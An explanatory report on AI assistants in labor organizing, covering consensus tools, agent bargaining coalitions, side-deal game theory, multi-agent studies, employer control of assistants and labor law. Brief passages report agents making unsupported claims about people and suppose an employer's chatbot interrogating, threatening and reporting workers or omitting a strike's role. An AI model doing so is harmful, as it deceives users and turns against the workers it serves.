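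Better service doesn't necessarily make members more active. Reiber and colleagues recount that UNISON, one of Britain's largest unions, tried online "virtual branches" in 2008. Its locals put a lot of work into them, but participation hardly changed, and some locals dropped out because of the cost. Reiber and colleagues attribute the poor results to the project coming from the union's leadership. As labor organizers, they may be inclined to that explanation, but in the unions they studied, workers ran the chats and used them to plan pickets and strikes. The main complaint there was too many messages (one member spoke of "1700 chats"), which an assistant could at least summarize.

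### Finding what a large group agrees on

A group of 100,000 drivers can't settle its demands in a meeting the way nurses on one ward can. Participants in Polis, a free online tool, submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's. They can't reply to one another, which prevents quarrels.

Christopher Small and colleagues explain the method in *Polis* (2021). The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It uses principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, to place people who voted alike near each other on a two-dimensional map. A clustering algorithm divides the people on the map into groups. To find statements that appeal across the groups, Polis takes the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies these shares together.

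Suppose 80 experienced drivers and 20 new ones fall into separate groups:

| Statement | Experienced drivers who agree | New drivers who agree | All drivers who agree | Shares multiplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The app should give experienced drivers the best trips | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 |
| The app should show what the passenger paid | 75% | 70% | 74% | 0.53 |

An ordinary poll would rank the two demands equally, but Polis puts the second far ahead because that demand wouldn't split the drivers. (The actual formula also moves each share towards 50% when few people have voted.) The 20 new drivers count for as much as the 80 experienced ones, which protects a minority but also lets a small group push a demand that most people want down the ranking. Polis records the views only of people who choose to take part, so it has the same weakness McAlevey saw in open meetings.

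The best-known use of Polis was Taiwan's 2015 public consultation on ride-hailing, in which participants first divided into supporters and opponents of Uber. According to Chris Horton's 2018 account in *MIT Technology Review*, both sides then began posting statements that might win over the other, on matters such as passenger safety and insurance. They ended up with seven statements that nearly everyone supported, and the government drew on them for new rules. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to vote on about 4,000 ideas for the area's future, and AI tools from Google summarized the results.

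The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes new statements, whereas Polis can only rank statements that people have written. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues reported the main trial in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). British participants, in groups of about five, each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to raise the minimum wage. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members ranked the most promising drafts and criticized the winner. The system then used their criticisms to write revised versions for a final vote.

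Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, though the mediator was another participant, not a professional. Members' views also moved about eight percentage points closer together. Melanie Garson, an expert on conflict resolution, told the *Guardian* that some minorities might be too small to influence a statement that affects them badly. She also pointed out that participants had no chance to build empathy by explaining their feelings to each other. Manon Revel and Théophile Pénigaud accept in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025) that such tools can help people discover what they might agree on, but warn against letting them make binding decisions or justify ones that officials have already made.

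### From a shared statement to joint action

A drivers' union could use either tool to find a demand that both experienced and new drivers support. Polis also publishes its results, which brings the agreement close to common knowledge. This might solve a coordination problem among the drivers, but not a free-rider problem.

In Taiwan and Kentucky, participants were advising a government, so they didn't need to do anything else together once they had agreed. The Habermas Machine trial measured how far group members agreed, not whether they would cooperate afterwards, and the members had written their opinions separately and had no particular reason to trust each other. When two of Han's volunteers argue over a letter, they find out whether they can work together, and they would lose that chance if an assistant settled the wording for them.

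In a very large group, the alternative to a statement written with the help of software may be one written by a few officials alone. A drivers' union could treat the software-assisted statement as a draft petition and ask members to take it to their coworkers in person. If 90% of drivers had agreed with it online but only 15% would sign it where the company could see their names, the union would know how much organizing it had left to do.

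### The dispute over using AI at all

Some union members think unions shouldn't be helping AI spread. Much of the argument concerns the American Federation of Teachers, which is setting up an AI training academy in New York with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its president, Randi Weingarten, argues that AI has great promise as well as dangers, and that teachers should be "in the driver's seat". The teacher activist Lois Weiner, quoted in Truthout (2026), replies that AI speeds up the privatization of public services and that unions should contest the idea that it is inevitable. She also objects that union leaders made the decision without an informed debate among members. Trevor Griffey, a labor historian and an officer of one of the union's locals, says the national union has put too much effort into helping teachers adapt and too little into building their power in school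 districts.

The academy's funders have something to gain. Roy Bahat, the venture capitalist who first proposed the academy, wrote that if it can work out how to train teachers to use AI, "maybe we can figure it out for other occupations." A union that depends on AI companies' money may find it awkward to campaign against them, even if the training is good.

Unions also disagree about data centers. National Nurses United and the flight attendants' union support a pause on building them, citing harm to health, the environment and workers' rights. Building trades unions oppose a pause because their members get well-paid construction jobs. The AFL-CIO wants rules for AI but not a pause. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that leaders at an AFL-CIO event stood under a banner reading "AI should work for us" and attacked software that monitors workers.

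Many of these objections don't apply to a union local that uses AI to search its own grievance files, since the local takes no company's money and replaces nobody's judgment. But it may still look inconsistent when it tells an employer not to do the same. CALM, a Canadian association of labor communicators, admits in *Advanced Communicators Day*, an announcement for a 2026 workshop, that what unions do with AI doesn't match what they say about it. The TUC's concerns include the price of licences, a shortage of technical staff and the risk of exposing members' data. But Stephenson argues that workers and employers already use AI every day, so a union that refuses to engage with it leaves its design to others.

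### Tools that workers design

In the 1970s, Scandinavian unions helped to design workplace technology by negotiating over the computer systems their members would use. *Participatory AI* (2025) argues that unions should do this again, because today's agreements rarely cover how a system works. Some agreements let unions block or inspect a system, though these rights don't include a say in its design. TechEquity's *Take the Mic* (2025) cites a transit contract in central Ohio that requires the union's consent before the agency introduces any self-driving vehicles. It also describes a Spanish agreement that entitles unions to details of the data behind a delivery platform's algorithm.

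There is still little research on unions designing their own AI tools. *The Future of Cyberunions in the Era of AI-Based Automation of Work* describes planned workshops in which union members would design them, but reports no results. Freelancers, like many app workers, tend to work in isolation. *Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers* (2026) argues that most current AI tools favour personal productivity and do little for the fragile relationships that let freelancers work together.

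*Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (2026), a study of how employers use technology against unions, is much more pessimistic. Its examples include hiring platforms, scheduling systems and internal messaging tools. It concludes that new tools for organizing are probably "doomed to fail" unless they also shift power to employees. That conclusion seems too sweeping for tools an employer doesn't run, such as a union's own contract database. But it fits one case in Reiber and colleagues' interviews, where workers reported layoffs over posts in their union's Slack, a workplace chat service.

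Ask Aya is the fullest current attempt at a tool that workers control. NDWA consulted 1,000 domestic workers before building it, and elected councils of nannies, cleaners and home care workers help decide what it may answer. Some members remain sceptical of AI. Bridgespan's *How Communities Led the National Domestic Workers Alliance's Use of AI* (2026) quotes Stephenson as saying that if workers collectively decided against building AI products, "we would stop." Ask Aya refers a worker to staff when the stakes are high, for instance if she may need a lawyer. It could also, with her permission, put her in touch with another worker who has had the same problem.

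## Agents that bargain for their users, singly or as a bloc

Once a group of workers has settled on a demand, their assistants could each seek the best terms for their own user, or they could act for a bargaining coalition, whose members negotiate together and accept or refuse one set of terms. The other side can try to break up a coalition with side deals, which offer individual members something in return for dropping out.

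### Ten thousand residents and a factory

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier makes an optimistic case for agents as bargainers. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could make a private deal that suited both better than either a ban or unlimited pollution. Such deals are rare because of transaction costs, the economists' term for the expense of finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and making sure the other side keeps its word.

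Krier expects advanced agents to remove most of these costs. A resident's agent would have details such as a child's asthma, which makes diesel fumes on the street especially harmful to that household. If a factory proposed to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition "in a nanosecond" and name one non-negotiable price for accepting them. Krier compares this coalition to a union and thinks it would solve the collective action problem instantly.

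In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues are more cautious. They expect agents to make it much cheaper to find out what people want, enforce commitments and verify identity, all of which a coalition needs. Agents could also bargain for longer than people, who usually want to get a negotiation over with, because an agent can keep many negotiations going for months at little cost.

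That would help drivers only up to a point, since they still have to pay rent while their agents wait for a better rate. The company would also have agents, which could negotiate separately with a thousand drivers in an afternoon. Shahidi and colleagues warn more generally that using an agent can make sense for each person and still leave people worse off overall, as when AI makes job applications so easy to write that they swamp employers.

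Krier does discuss one way a coalition could fail. Suppose a developer wants to put up an ugly building and needs every homeowner's agreement, and one owner demands an absurd price. Krier suggests a bargaining club, in which each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept. Software turns the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if the developer accepts, every owner gets the same payment. Krier argues that exaggerating is pointless, because it can make the deal fail and won't increase the owner's payment.

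The owner with the highest minimum, however, can gain by exaggerating it. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $40,000, and the developer would pay up to $180,000 in total. If all three must receive the same payment, each has to get at least $40,000, for a total of $120,000. If the third owner claims to need $55,000, the total rises to $165,000, the developer still agrees, and the third owner gets an extra $15,000. The exaggeration backfires only if it pushes the total past the developer's limit.

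Krier proposes two further measures to deal with such owners. Owners would have to pay a regular fee in proportion to the price they named, so claiming $10 million would soon become expensive. A coalition that blocked a project would also have to compensate people who lost out as a result, such as tenants facing higher rents. Both measures could deter absurd demands. But an owner who planned to ask for $10 million would be unlikely to pay the fee voluntarily, so someone would have to impose it. And if the compensation rule applied to labor disputes, drivers who refused a low rate could owe passengers for the rides they missed.

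These measures deal with people who ask for too much, but members who accept too little, or who leave the bargaining to everyone else, are often a greater threat to a workers' coalition.

### When bargaining costs nothing

Mancur Olson later returned to this problem with fellow economist Avinash Dixit in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997). They point out that an agreement is fully voluntary only if people can also choose not to take part in the bargaining. Someone who stays away can then free ride on whatever the others agree to pay for. In their model, even costless bargaining can lead to outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to ideal, and very small transaction costs are enough to upset the ideal outcome. Krier imagines agents cutting a $10,000 legal bill to pennies, but even pennies might matter here. Dixit and Olson's remedy is a form of coercion.

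In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen found that two parties in their model always reach an efficient agreement, but three or more may fail to because participation is voluntary. Coase's polluter and neighbour are therefore a much easier case than Krier's 10,000 residents.

Excluding outsiders from the benefit may not solve the problem either. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) gives examples in which some people gain by staying away while others provide a benefit and then negotiating for access to it.

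People may cooperate more than these models predict. When Hong and Lim (2016) ran Dixit and Olson's game in a laboratory, groups fell short of the ideal by less than the theory implied, especially when there were more players.

### Five workers and a side deal

Suppose five workers want a raise worth 100 to each of them. The employer will grant it if at least four hold out against its current terms, and must then pay all five, including anyone who settled. Holding out costs a worker 20 in lost pay. The employer offers 10 to any worker who settles.

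| Other workers holding out | Result for a worker who holds out | Result for a worker who settles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four | 80 | 110 |
| Three | 80 | 10 |
| Two or fewer | −20 | 10 |

If all five settle, nobody can do better by holding out alone, so that outcome is stable, and it costs the employer 50 instead of 500. Holding out together isn't stable, because any one of the five can gain 30 by settling.

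There is also a stable outcome in which four workers hold out and one settles. The one who settles gets 110, and none of the four can do better by settling too, because each of them is needed to win the raise. The workers would much prefer this to all settling, but each would like to be the one who settles. If two settle, the other three lose 20 each and nobody gets the raise.

Compared with settling, holding out costs the worker 30: 20 in lost pay and the 10 the worker turns down. It gains the worker 100 only if exactly three of the other four hold out. An assistant that considered only its user's result should therefore recommend holding out if the chance of that is above 30%.

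Suppose the other four workers decide independently and each is 50% likely to hold out. The chance that exactly three will is then 25%, so the assistant should recommend settling. If each is 75% likely to hold out, that chance rises to 42%, and the assistant should recommend holding out. If each is 95% likely, it falls to 17%, because all four will probably hold out anyway, and the assistant should again recommend settling. If all five workers had assistants that started from the same 95% estimate, all five would settle and lose the raise.

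Agents could pass messages among the workers in a fraction of a second without changing any number in the table.

### Buying off the first two

Whether an offer of 10 succeeds depends on what the workers expect each other to do. To be certain of success, the employer can pay more to fewer people. Suppose it offers two workers 81 each. Both do better by settling, whatever the others do, because holding out never brings more than 80. The other three cannot reach four on their own, so they settle even if they get nothing, to avoid losing 20. Defeating the raise this way costs the employer 162.

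Economists call this strategy divide and conquer. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) analyzes the general situation, in which one party contracts separately with many people whose deals affect each other. *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan, 2025) shows how to rank the people in a large class of such cases so that each accepts in turn.

A rule against treating workers differently would make the strategy more expensive. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studied the effects of such rules. An employer that wanted to be certain would have to offer each of the five workers 81, for a total of 405, which is much more than 162 but still less than 500. The rule also wouldn't stop the employer from offering everyone 10 and hoping they would be too nervous to refuse.

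It is less clear whether the workers would be better off knowing each other's offers. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide-and-conquer offers can work when everyone can see them but not when they are private. This result depends on the assumption that someone who gets an unexpected offer doesn't change their mind about what the others are getting. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer list labor relations among the situations it applies to.

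The example suggests why. If all five workers expect the raise to fail, even the first two will settle for much less than 81, so an employer that can cut their offers in secret has no reason to offer more. The workers then lose the raise and get even less in return. If four workers were holding out, one secret offer of 81 to any of them would also defeat the raise, and the other three would lose 20 each.

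Buyers can have a similar interest in keeping sellers apart. Shahidi and colleagues mention that Disney bought the land for Walt Disney World anonymously, so that the owners couldn't raise their prices.

Assistants could report every side deal to the group as soon as the employer offered it. The other workers could then offer the person considering it something to stay, though the employer might outbid them. But if the assistants reported that two people had already settled, the remaining three would know they had lost.

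### Pledges that take effect together

The workers could do much better with a conditional pledge. Each signs a promise to hold out, which takes effect only if all five sign. If the other four have signed, a worker who signs gets 80. A worker who refuses cancels the pledge, and if everyone then settles, that worker gets 10. No one can free ride on the pledge, because it produces no raise unless everyone signs. Pledges like this don't need AI. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter, for example, charges a project's backers only if the project reaches its funding target.

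The pledge is weak because one refusal defeats it. A worker about to miss a rent payment might put the cost of holding out at 95 instead of 20, and so would rather take the 10. The employer could also pay one worker 81 not to sign and then settle with the other four for 10 each, or 121 in total.

The group could let the pledge take effect with only four signatures. It would then survive one refusal, but a worker who expected the other four to sign could again get 110 by refusing. Larger groups face the same trade-off. Raising the threshold toward full membership makes the pledge easier to block, while lowering it lets more people benefit without joining.

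Workers also have to keep the pledge after signing it. When all five hold out, each gets 80 but could get 110 by settling. If settling early meant forfeiting a deposit of 35, a worker who settled would get only 75. Krier suggests automated escrow, in which a neutral system holds the money, for agreements too small to be worth taking to court. But the employer could offer to cover the lost deposit, and workers with no savings might be unable to put one up.

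Alternatively, the group could plan for one worker to settle. If four hold out and one settles, the four get 80 each and the fifth gets 110. If the fifth then gives 6 to each of the others, they all end up with 86, which is better than the 80 each would get if all five held out. The worker who settled would no longer be a free rider, provided the others could count on the payment.

### Handing over the decision

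A bloc might want its members to let their assistants refuse offers for them, because a pledge is of little use if members can change their minds whenever an offer arrives. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested how willing people are to hand over decisions in a negotiation by having 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player privately knew what each colour was worth to them. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined.

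Every group played three nine-turn games, with a different kind of help from the same AI model in each game. Players could ignore the help on any turn.

| Kind of help | What the AI did | Players who would choose it for another game | Change in the group's gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advisor | Suggested a move, which the player could alter | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | Commented on the player's own planned move | 15% | +2.6 points |
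| Delegate | Moved without asking | 19% | +8.4 points |

The other 21% wanted no AI. The last column compares the groups with people who played without AI. Those people achieved about 54% of the largest possible gain.

Players preferred the advisor by a wide margin, although only the delegate seemed to help much. The delegate's effect was statistically significant by itself but not after correcting for three comparisons. The players without AI also came from an earlier experiment, so players weren't randomly assigned to play with or without AI.

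Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to people's caution. Players changed 29% of the offers the advisor drafted for them, more often making them smaller than larger. Time pressure may have contributed, because players with an advisor spent about ten seconds of a 60-second turn waiting for its reply.

When a delegate was available, players who never used it to make an offer earned about 22% more than people in the earlier experiment, and slightly more than players who did use it. Those who never used it may just have been better players who trusted their own judgment. But if delegates improve the trades available to everyone, each player has some reason to let others delegate instead.

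These players were trading with each other, so the experiment didn't test how a group bargains with an outsider. Their preference for an advisor would still be a problem for a bloc, because a member who has the final say on every offer can also accept a side deal. Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent acts unless its user objects within a set time. In a labor dispute, the employer could use that time to make the user a better offer.

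### Separate agents or one coordinator

Even assistants whose users want to cooperate may do it badly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with using a single coordinator agent for everyone. In one set of tests, groups of 4, 8 or 16 people ordered food together under a spending limit or booked shared lodging. One person in each group had a particular request, such as to order only a side dish or to pay a larger share to help the others.

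With a coordinator, the final order or booking met the request 88% of the time when the model was Claude Opus 5 and 75% when it was Claude Sonnet 5. When separate agents messaged each other, the figures fell to 44% and 37%. Two OpenAI models also did better with a coordinator.

The main problem seems to have been timing. In nearly all the completed orders, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But the agent had read the message before placing the order in only 47% to 67% of them, depending on the model. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed attempts with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46% without the check. With Sonnet 5, 62% succeeded, compared with 30%.

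Written rules helped, but much less than the coordinator did. Agents instructed to consult everyone before ordering honored the request about 60% of the time. A drivers' group might need software that stops an assistant from accepting any offer until it has read the group's latest decision, because the assistant could otherwise go against that decision by accident.

In a test where researchers' agents shared a limited computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead agent helped. With instructions to put the most valuable work first, teams with a lead agent beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight, but not sixteen.

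In more than half of the food and travel tests with the two Claude models, at least one agent also made a claim about a person that it had no evidence for. The exact rate is uncertain because Opus 5, one of the two models, identified these claims, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgments against human ones. Still, if an assistant reports that 900 drivers have pledged to log off, the group should have some way to confirm it.

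These results are fairly good evidence for having one agent negotiate for a whole group, much as a union does. But the users in the tests were competing for something they shared, and no employer was trying to split them up. The coordinator also fully controlled the order, whereas a worker can settle without asking the negotiator.

### Unequal agents

If people bargain separately, those with weaker assistants could also be at a disadvantage without noticing. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents, negotiating by themselves, bought and sold the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. In the version whose deals people honored by exchanging the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

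In two simulated versions, each employee's agent was randomly assigned to run on Claude Opus 4.5 or a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all versions, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was only $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another version.

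People gave the two models' deals nearly identical fairness ratings. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect on the prices it got, so a worker probably couldn't make up for a weaker assistant by telling it to be tough. These were friendly sales among colleagues at an AI company, but an employer with money at stake might use a stronger agent much more ruthlessly.

An employer might also find the coalition members with the weakest assistants and offer them side deals first. A shared negotiator would remove the differences in quality within the group, and a thousand drivers could together pay for a much better one than most of them could afford alone. Krier proposes publicly funded agents for people on low incomes, modeled on public defenders. That would give everyone an agent, though not necessarily one as good as the employer's.

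### What a bloc of agents would need

In the chip game, the shared orders and the office market, agents dealt with each other or with each other's users. None bargained as a bloc against an employer, a landlord or a seller. Technology that lets agents make binding promises to each other is still at the research stage.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, is supporting work on how AI agents can make commitments that others can verify. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) proposes that agents use cryptography or secure hardware to prove they are bound to a future action. An assistant might use this to prove to other members of a bloc that it will refuse side deals. ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes a project on contracts between AI agents that don't trust each other. A public arena for testing how well agents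 coordinate should open in early 2027, according to the *Scaling Trust* programme page. ARIA also worries that agents could use such tools to form cartels, and that unequal access to the tools would worsen inequality.

An agreement that binds the assistant wouldn't necessarily bind its user. A driver whose assistant declines every offer below the agreed rate can still open the app and accept one by hand. So a conditional pledge would have to commit the person too, for instance through a deposit, and the group would need a way to tell who had broken it.

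The group would also have to verify its members. If a pledge takes effect with four signatures and one of them is fake, three workers hold out, lose 20 each and get nothing. An employer could add the fake signature. Proof of personhood, such as the iris scans that Shahidi and colleagues discuss, could stop one person from signing ten times, but it wouldn't show that the person worked for the company. The group would need something like the official list of drivers in California to check that.

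Before any offer arrived, members would have to agree on how to divide the gains. Suppose the employer offered 90 each to four of the five workers and nothing to the fifth. It would pay 360 instead of 500. The four would have reason to accept, because each would end up with only 80 if all five held out. If the group had already agreed to divide any settlement equally, the same offer would be worth 72 to each worker, and they would do better by holding out for the raise.

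Finally, each user would have to agree to give up side deals. An assistant would normally be failing its user if it turned down an offer that would leave them with 110 instead of 80. It could legitimately do so if the user, after seeing the figures, had agreed in advance that it should refuse such offers until a certain date. Whether the law allows workers to make that agreement is a separate question. A humane version would release anyone who could no longer pay the rent, but an employer that knew about the exception could target its offers at those people.

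## Who controls the assistant and what the law allows

A group of assistants can resist a company together only if the company doesn't control them. But the most convenient assistant for a driver may be the one in the company's app, and many office workers get theirs from their employer. The same model could answer a question about falling pay quite differently depending on who runs it.

| Who runs the assistant | What the owner can see | What the owner can have it say | What the owner earns from |
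| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The employer or platform | Conversations on accounts it supplies, and everyone's pay records | Company policy, with some remedies first and others left out | The users' work, so lower pay can mean higher profit |
| A general AI company | Conversations on its service, and any records users upload | Whatever its general rules allow | Subscriptions, business customers and sometimes advertising |
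| The user or a membership organization | What the user or the members choose to share | Whatever the user or the members decide | Dues and grants, or nothing |

A ride-hailing company can best answer the driver, because it can check at once whether everyone's pay fell, but it has the least reason to do so. A general AI company gains little from low pay for drivers, but it sells to employers, and a large customer may want an assistant that sticks to company policy. Unions have a bias too, because they depend on dues. A union's assistant may recommend joining when a well-written appeal would be enough.

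### Platform agents and agent advocates

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) call an assistant a "platform agent" if the company whose service it mediates controls it, and an "agent advocate" if its user does. They argue that platforms already stand between two sides, such as drivers and passengers, take a cut, and decide what each side sees. An agent that had also learned someone's habits and worries over several years could steer that person much more precisely than today's feeds and rankings do.

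They expect platform agents to come first. Platforms already have the users and the data, and they need a return on the billions they have put into AI. They can also buy or obstruct rivals. Once an agent has built up detailed information about its user, switching to another means starting over.

Kapoor and colleagues propose several ways to change this. They say governments should give the public access to computing power and capable AI models that platforms don't own, because a small company that builds on a platform's model could lose access to it. Developers should agree on open standards so that agents from different makers can communicate and prove who is responsible for them. Independent clearinghouses would check agents' transactions for fraud and collusion. Regulators should stop platforms from blocking users' agents and make it easy for people to take their data elsewhere.

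Drivers would probably notice the third proposal first, since an assistant can't read or decline offers if Uber locks it out of the app. The clearinghouses could be a problem for drivers, however, because a thousand agents that all refuse the same rate look much like a cartel, and someone would have to decide whether to allow that.

Kapoor and colleagues are also ambivalent about collective action. They suggest in making their case that advocates could do some of the work of coordinating users, whom platforms keep apart, but they concede in answering objections that advocates don't address collective action problems, though they don't necessarily make them worse. They still call advocates a Pareto improvement on platform agents, meaning that somebody gains and nobody loses.

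That is plausible if the alternative is an employer's agent, which would urge every worker to settle. But without an assistant, some workers would have held out from loyalty to their colleagues and never worked out what they stood to gain by settling. In the example of five workers and a side deal, an advocate loyal to one worker would recommend settling whenever the other four seemed likely to hold out. This could leave those four worse off than if their colleague had no assistant.

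Kapoor and colleagues say that making an assistant loyal to even a single user is far from a solved problem. They also admit that a company that starts out building user advocates may later find platform agents more profitable.

### What an employer can read and rule out

Suppose a nurse asks the hospital's ChatGPT account how to start a union. The hospital's administrator may be able to access, export, audit or delete her prompts, files and conversation history, depending on the hospital's settings and the law, according to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*. On the Enterprise and Edu plans, compliance logs include messages from chats she has locked with a PIN, according to the *Compliance API documentation*. Only the workspace's owner can grant access to those messages. On the Business plan, coworkers don't automatically see each other's chats, according to *Managing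 data sharing and privacy in ChatGPT Business*.

Anthropic's business plans work similarly. The customer's "Primary Owner" can request exports that may contain an employee's conversations, uploaded files and usage patterns, according to Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my team?*

The nurse could switch to a personal account, which stays separate even if she is signed in to both. But OpenAI warns that an organization can later take control of an account its user manages, for instance by claiming the account's email domain, so someone who signed up with a work address may lose the privacy they started with. None of these documents show how often employers read conversations, but a nurse who thinks the hospital might be reading hers may decide not to ask.

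An employer can also influence the assistant's answers. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which its models put OpenAI's instructions first, then the developer's, then the user's. A delivery company that builds an assistant on one of these models is the developer, so it could tell the assistant to discuss only schedules and refer every question about pay to a help page. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) adds red lines that no instruction can override, but they concern severe harms such as terrorism and forced labor.

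Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives users more protection against the businesses that deploy it. A business may limit what Claude discusses but may not turn it against users' basic interests, and Claude should tell users when it can't help with something so that they can look elsewhere. These rules are general, so they would also apply to questions about unions. An employer could bar Claude from discussing unions, but Claude should still tell a worker who asks that it can't help with the subject.

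The AI companies also restrict surveillance by their customers. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids using agents to track people's online activities "without notification or consent". OpenAI's policy restricts "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may allow lawful monitoring, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*. An employer whose staff handbook mentions monitoring could argue that it has given notice and that the monitoring is authorized, so neither rule protects workers much.

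### How employers have watched for organizing

Employers were looking for signs of organizing well before they could give workers AI assistants. In 2020 Business Insider reported that Whole Foods, Amazon's grocery chain, scored its stores on how likely they were to unionize. The scores drew on more than two dozen measures, including staff turnover, racial diversity and distance to the nearest union office. The same year, Motherboard reported that Amazon staff had been collecting posts from delivery drivers' private Facebook groups, including posts about planned strikes. Amazon said this fell short of its standards and that it had stopped.

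In 2022 The Intercept obtained plans for an Amazon staff messaging app that would automatically block words such as "union", "grievance" and "pay raise". Amazon said it had not approved the app. Workers soon learn to avoid banned words, but a language model could recognize a complaint about pay however they phrased it.

Employers already use AI to analyze what staff write to each other. CNBC reported in 2024 that the software company Aware named Walmart, Delta and Starbucks among the customers using its AI to analyze workplace messages for things like mood and "toxicity". Aware said this tool reported on groups, though a separate one could identify individuals in serious cases. The report doesn't establish that any customer used either tool against a union. But a sudden drop in mood at one store might interest a manager for the same reason as the scores at Whole Foods.

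Software can also penalize strikers without detecting a strike. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna against Deliveroo, whose system reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. An assistant that ranks workers by reliability could do the same. If a worker asked it why they had lost the good shifts, it might truthfully cite their attendance without mentioning the strike.

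### Which workers US labor law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees in the United States when they act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Two nurses who compare their wages are covered, and so is one nurse who tries to get others to join her. An employee who complains only on her own behalf generally isn't covered, although other laws may protect some complaints, such as those about discrimination. An assistant that suggests a private appeal when a joint letter is possible may therefore be suggesting the legally riskier option.

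No court seems to have decided whether talking to an assistant can count as preparing for joint action. A nurse who asks for help writing to her colleagues would have a better case than one who only complains about her manager.

Employers may argue against a union, but they may not coercively question workers about it, promise them benefits for staying out, threaten them or spy on their organizing. An employer's chatbot could do all four in one conversation if it asked a nurse why she wanted a union, hinted at a raise, warned that her ward might close and passed the transcript to management.

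In 2022 the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board warned in a memo that intrusive monitoring software could violate the National Labor Relations Act, which the board enforces. An acting general counsel withdrew the memo in February 2025. Spying on workers' organizing remains illegal, but the board can't fine an employer for it. It usually orders the employer to stop, post a notice and make up any lost wages.

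The act excludes independent contractors. If a ride-hailing company closes a driver's account for organizing, the driver has to show that they are really an employee before the act can help. The act also excludes domestic workers in private homes, including many of the people for whom the National Domestic Workers Alliance built Ask Aya.

### When contractors agree on a price

Contractors who act together also risk breaking competition law, which treats them as separate businesses. In 1983 about 100 private lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., refused new cases until the city raised their pay. The city gave in, but in 1990 the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal price fixing.

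American law exempts labor disputes from competition rules. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled that this exemption let jockeys in Puerto Rico refuse to race over their pay, even if they were contractors, because the dispute was about payment for their labor. The ruling helps drivers, although a company could reply that part of a driver's pay is for the use of a car. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the competition rules, said it also thought the exemption could cover contractors. A later commission can change that policy, and companies can sue regardless. The state laws that let drivers bargain reduce the legal risk by putting negotiations under state supervision.

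Using a shared assistant doesn't remove the problem, because businesses can form an illegal agreement through software without speaking to each other. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving Lithuanian travel agencies that used the same booking system, Eturas. The system's administrator had sent them a message saying that it would cap their online discounts at 3%. The court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined the plan unless, for example, it had publicly distanced itself or reported it. Proof that the message had been sent wasn't enough on its own to show that an agency knew of it.

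Suppose an assistant tells 1,000 self-employed couriers that it will decline every order under $7 for all of them. The announcement makes the plan common knowledge. In a jurisdiction that treats the couriers as competing businesses, it is also good evidence that they agreed to fix a price. A public count of how many couriers had lost pay would be legally safer but would do less to coordinate them.

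American authorities have been taking more interest in shared pricing tools, though with sellers in mind. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that landlords fed private data into its software, which recommended rents. California has restricted pricing tools shared by competitors since January 2026. Drivers who pool their records to set a minimum fare could break rules meant for landlords, unless the labor exemption covers them.

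Contractors are better placed in the EU. The European Commission's 2022 guidelines state that collective agreements on the working conditions of some "solo self-employed" people, who work alone and rely mainly on their own labor, fall outside the EU's ban on cartels. The guidelines cover people who:

- earn at least half of their annual work income from one customer
- work side by side with that customer's employees, doing similar work
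- work through a digital labor platform

The Commission promises not to intervene when others negotiate with a company that has at least ten staff or more than €2 million in annual turnover.

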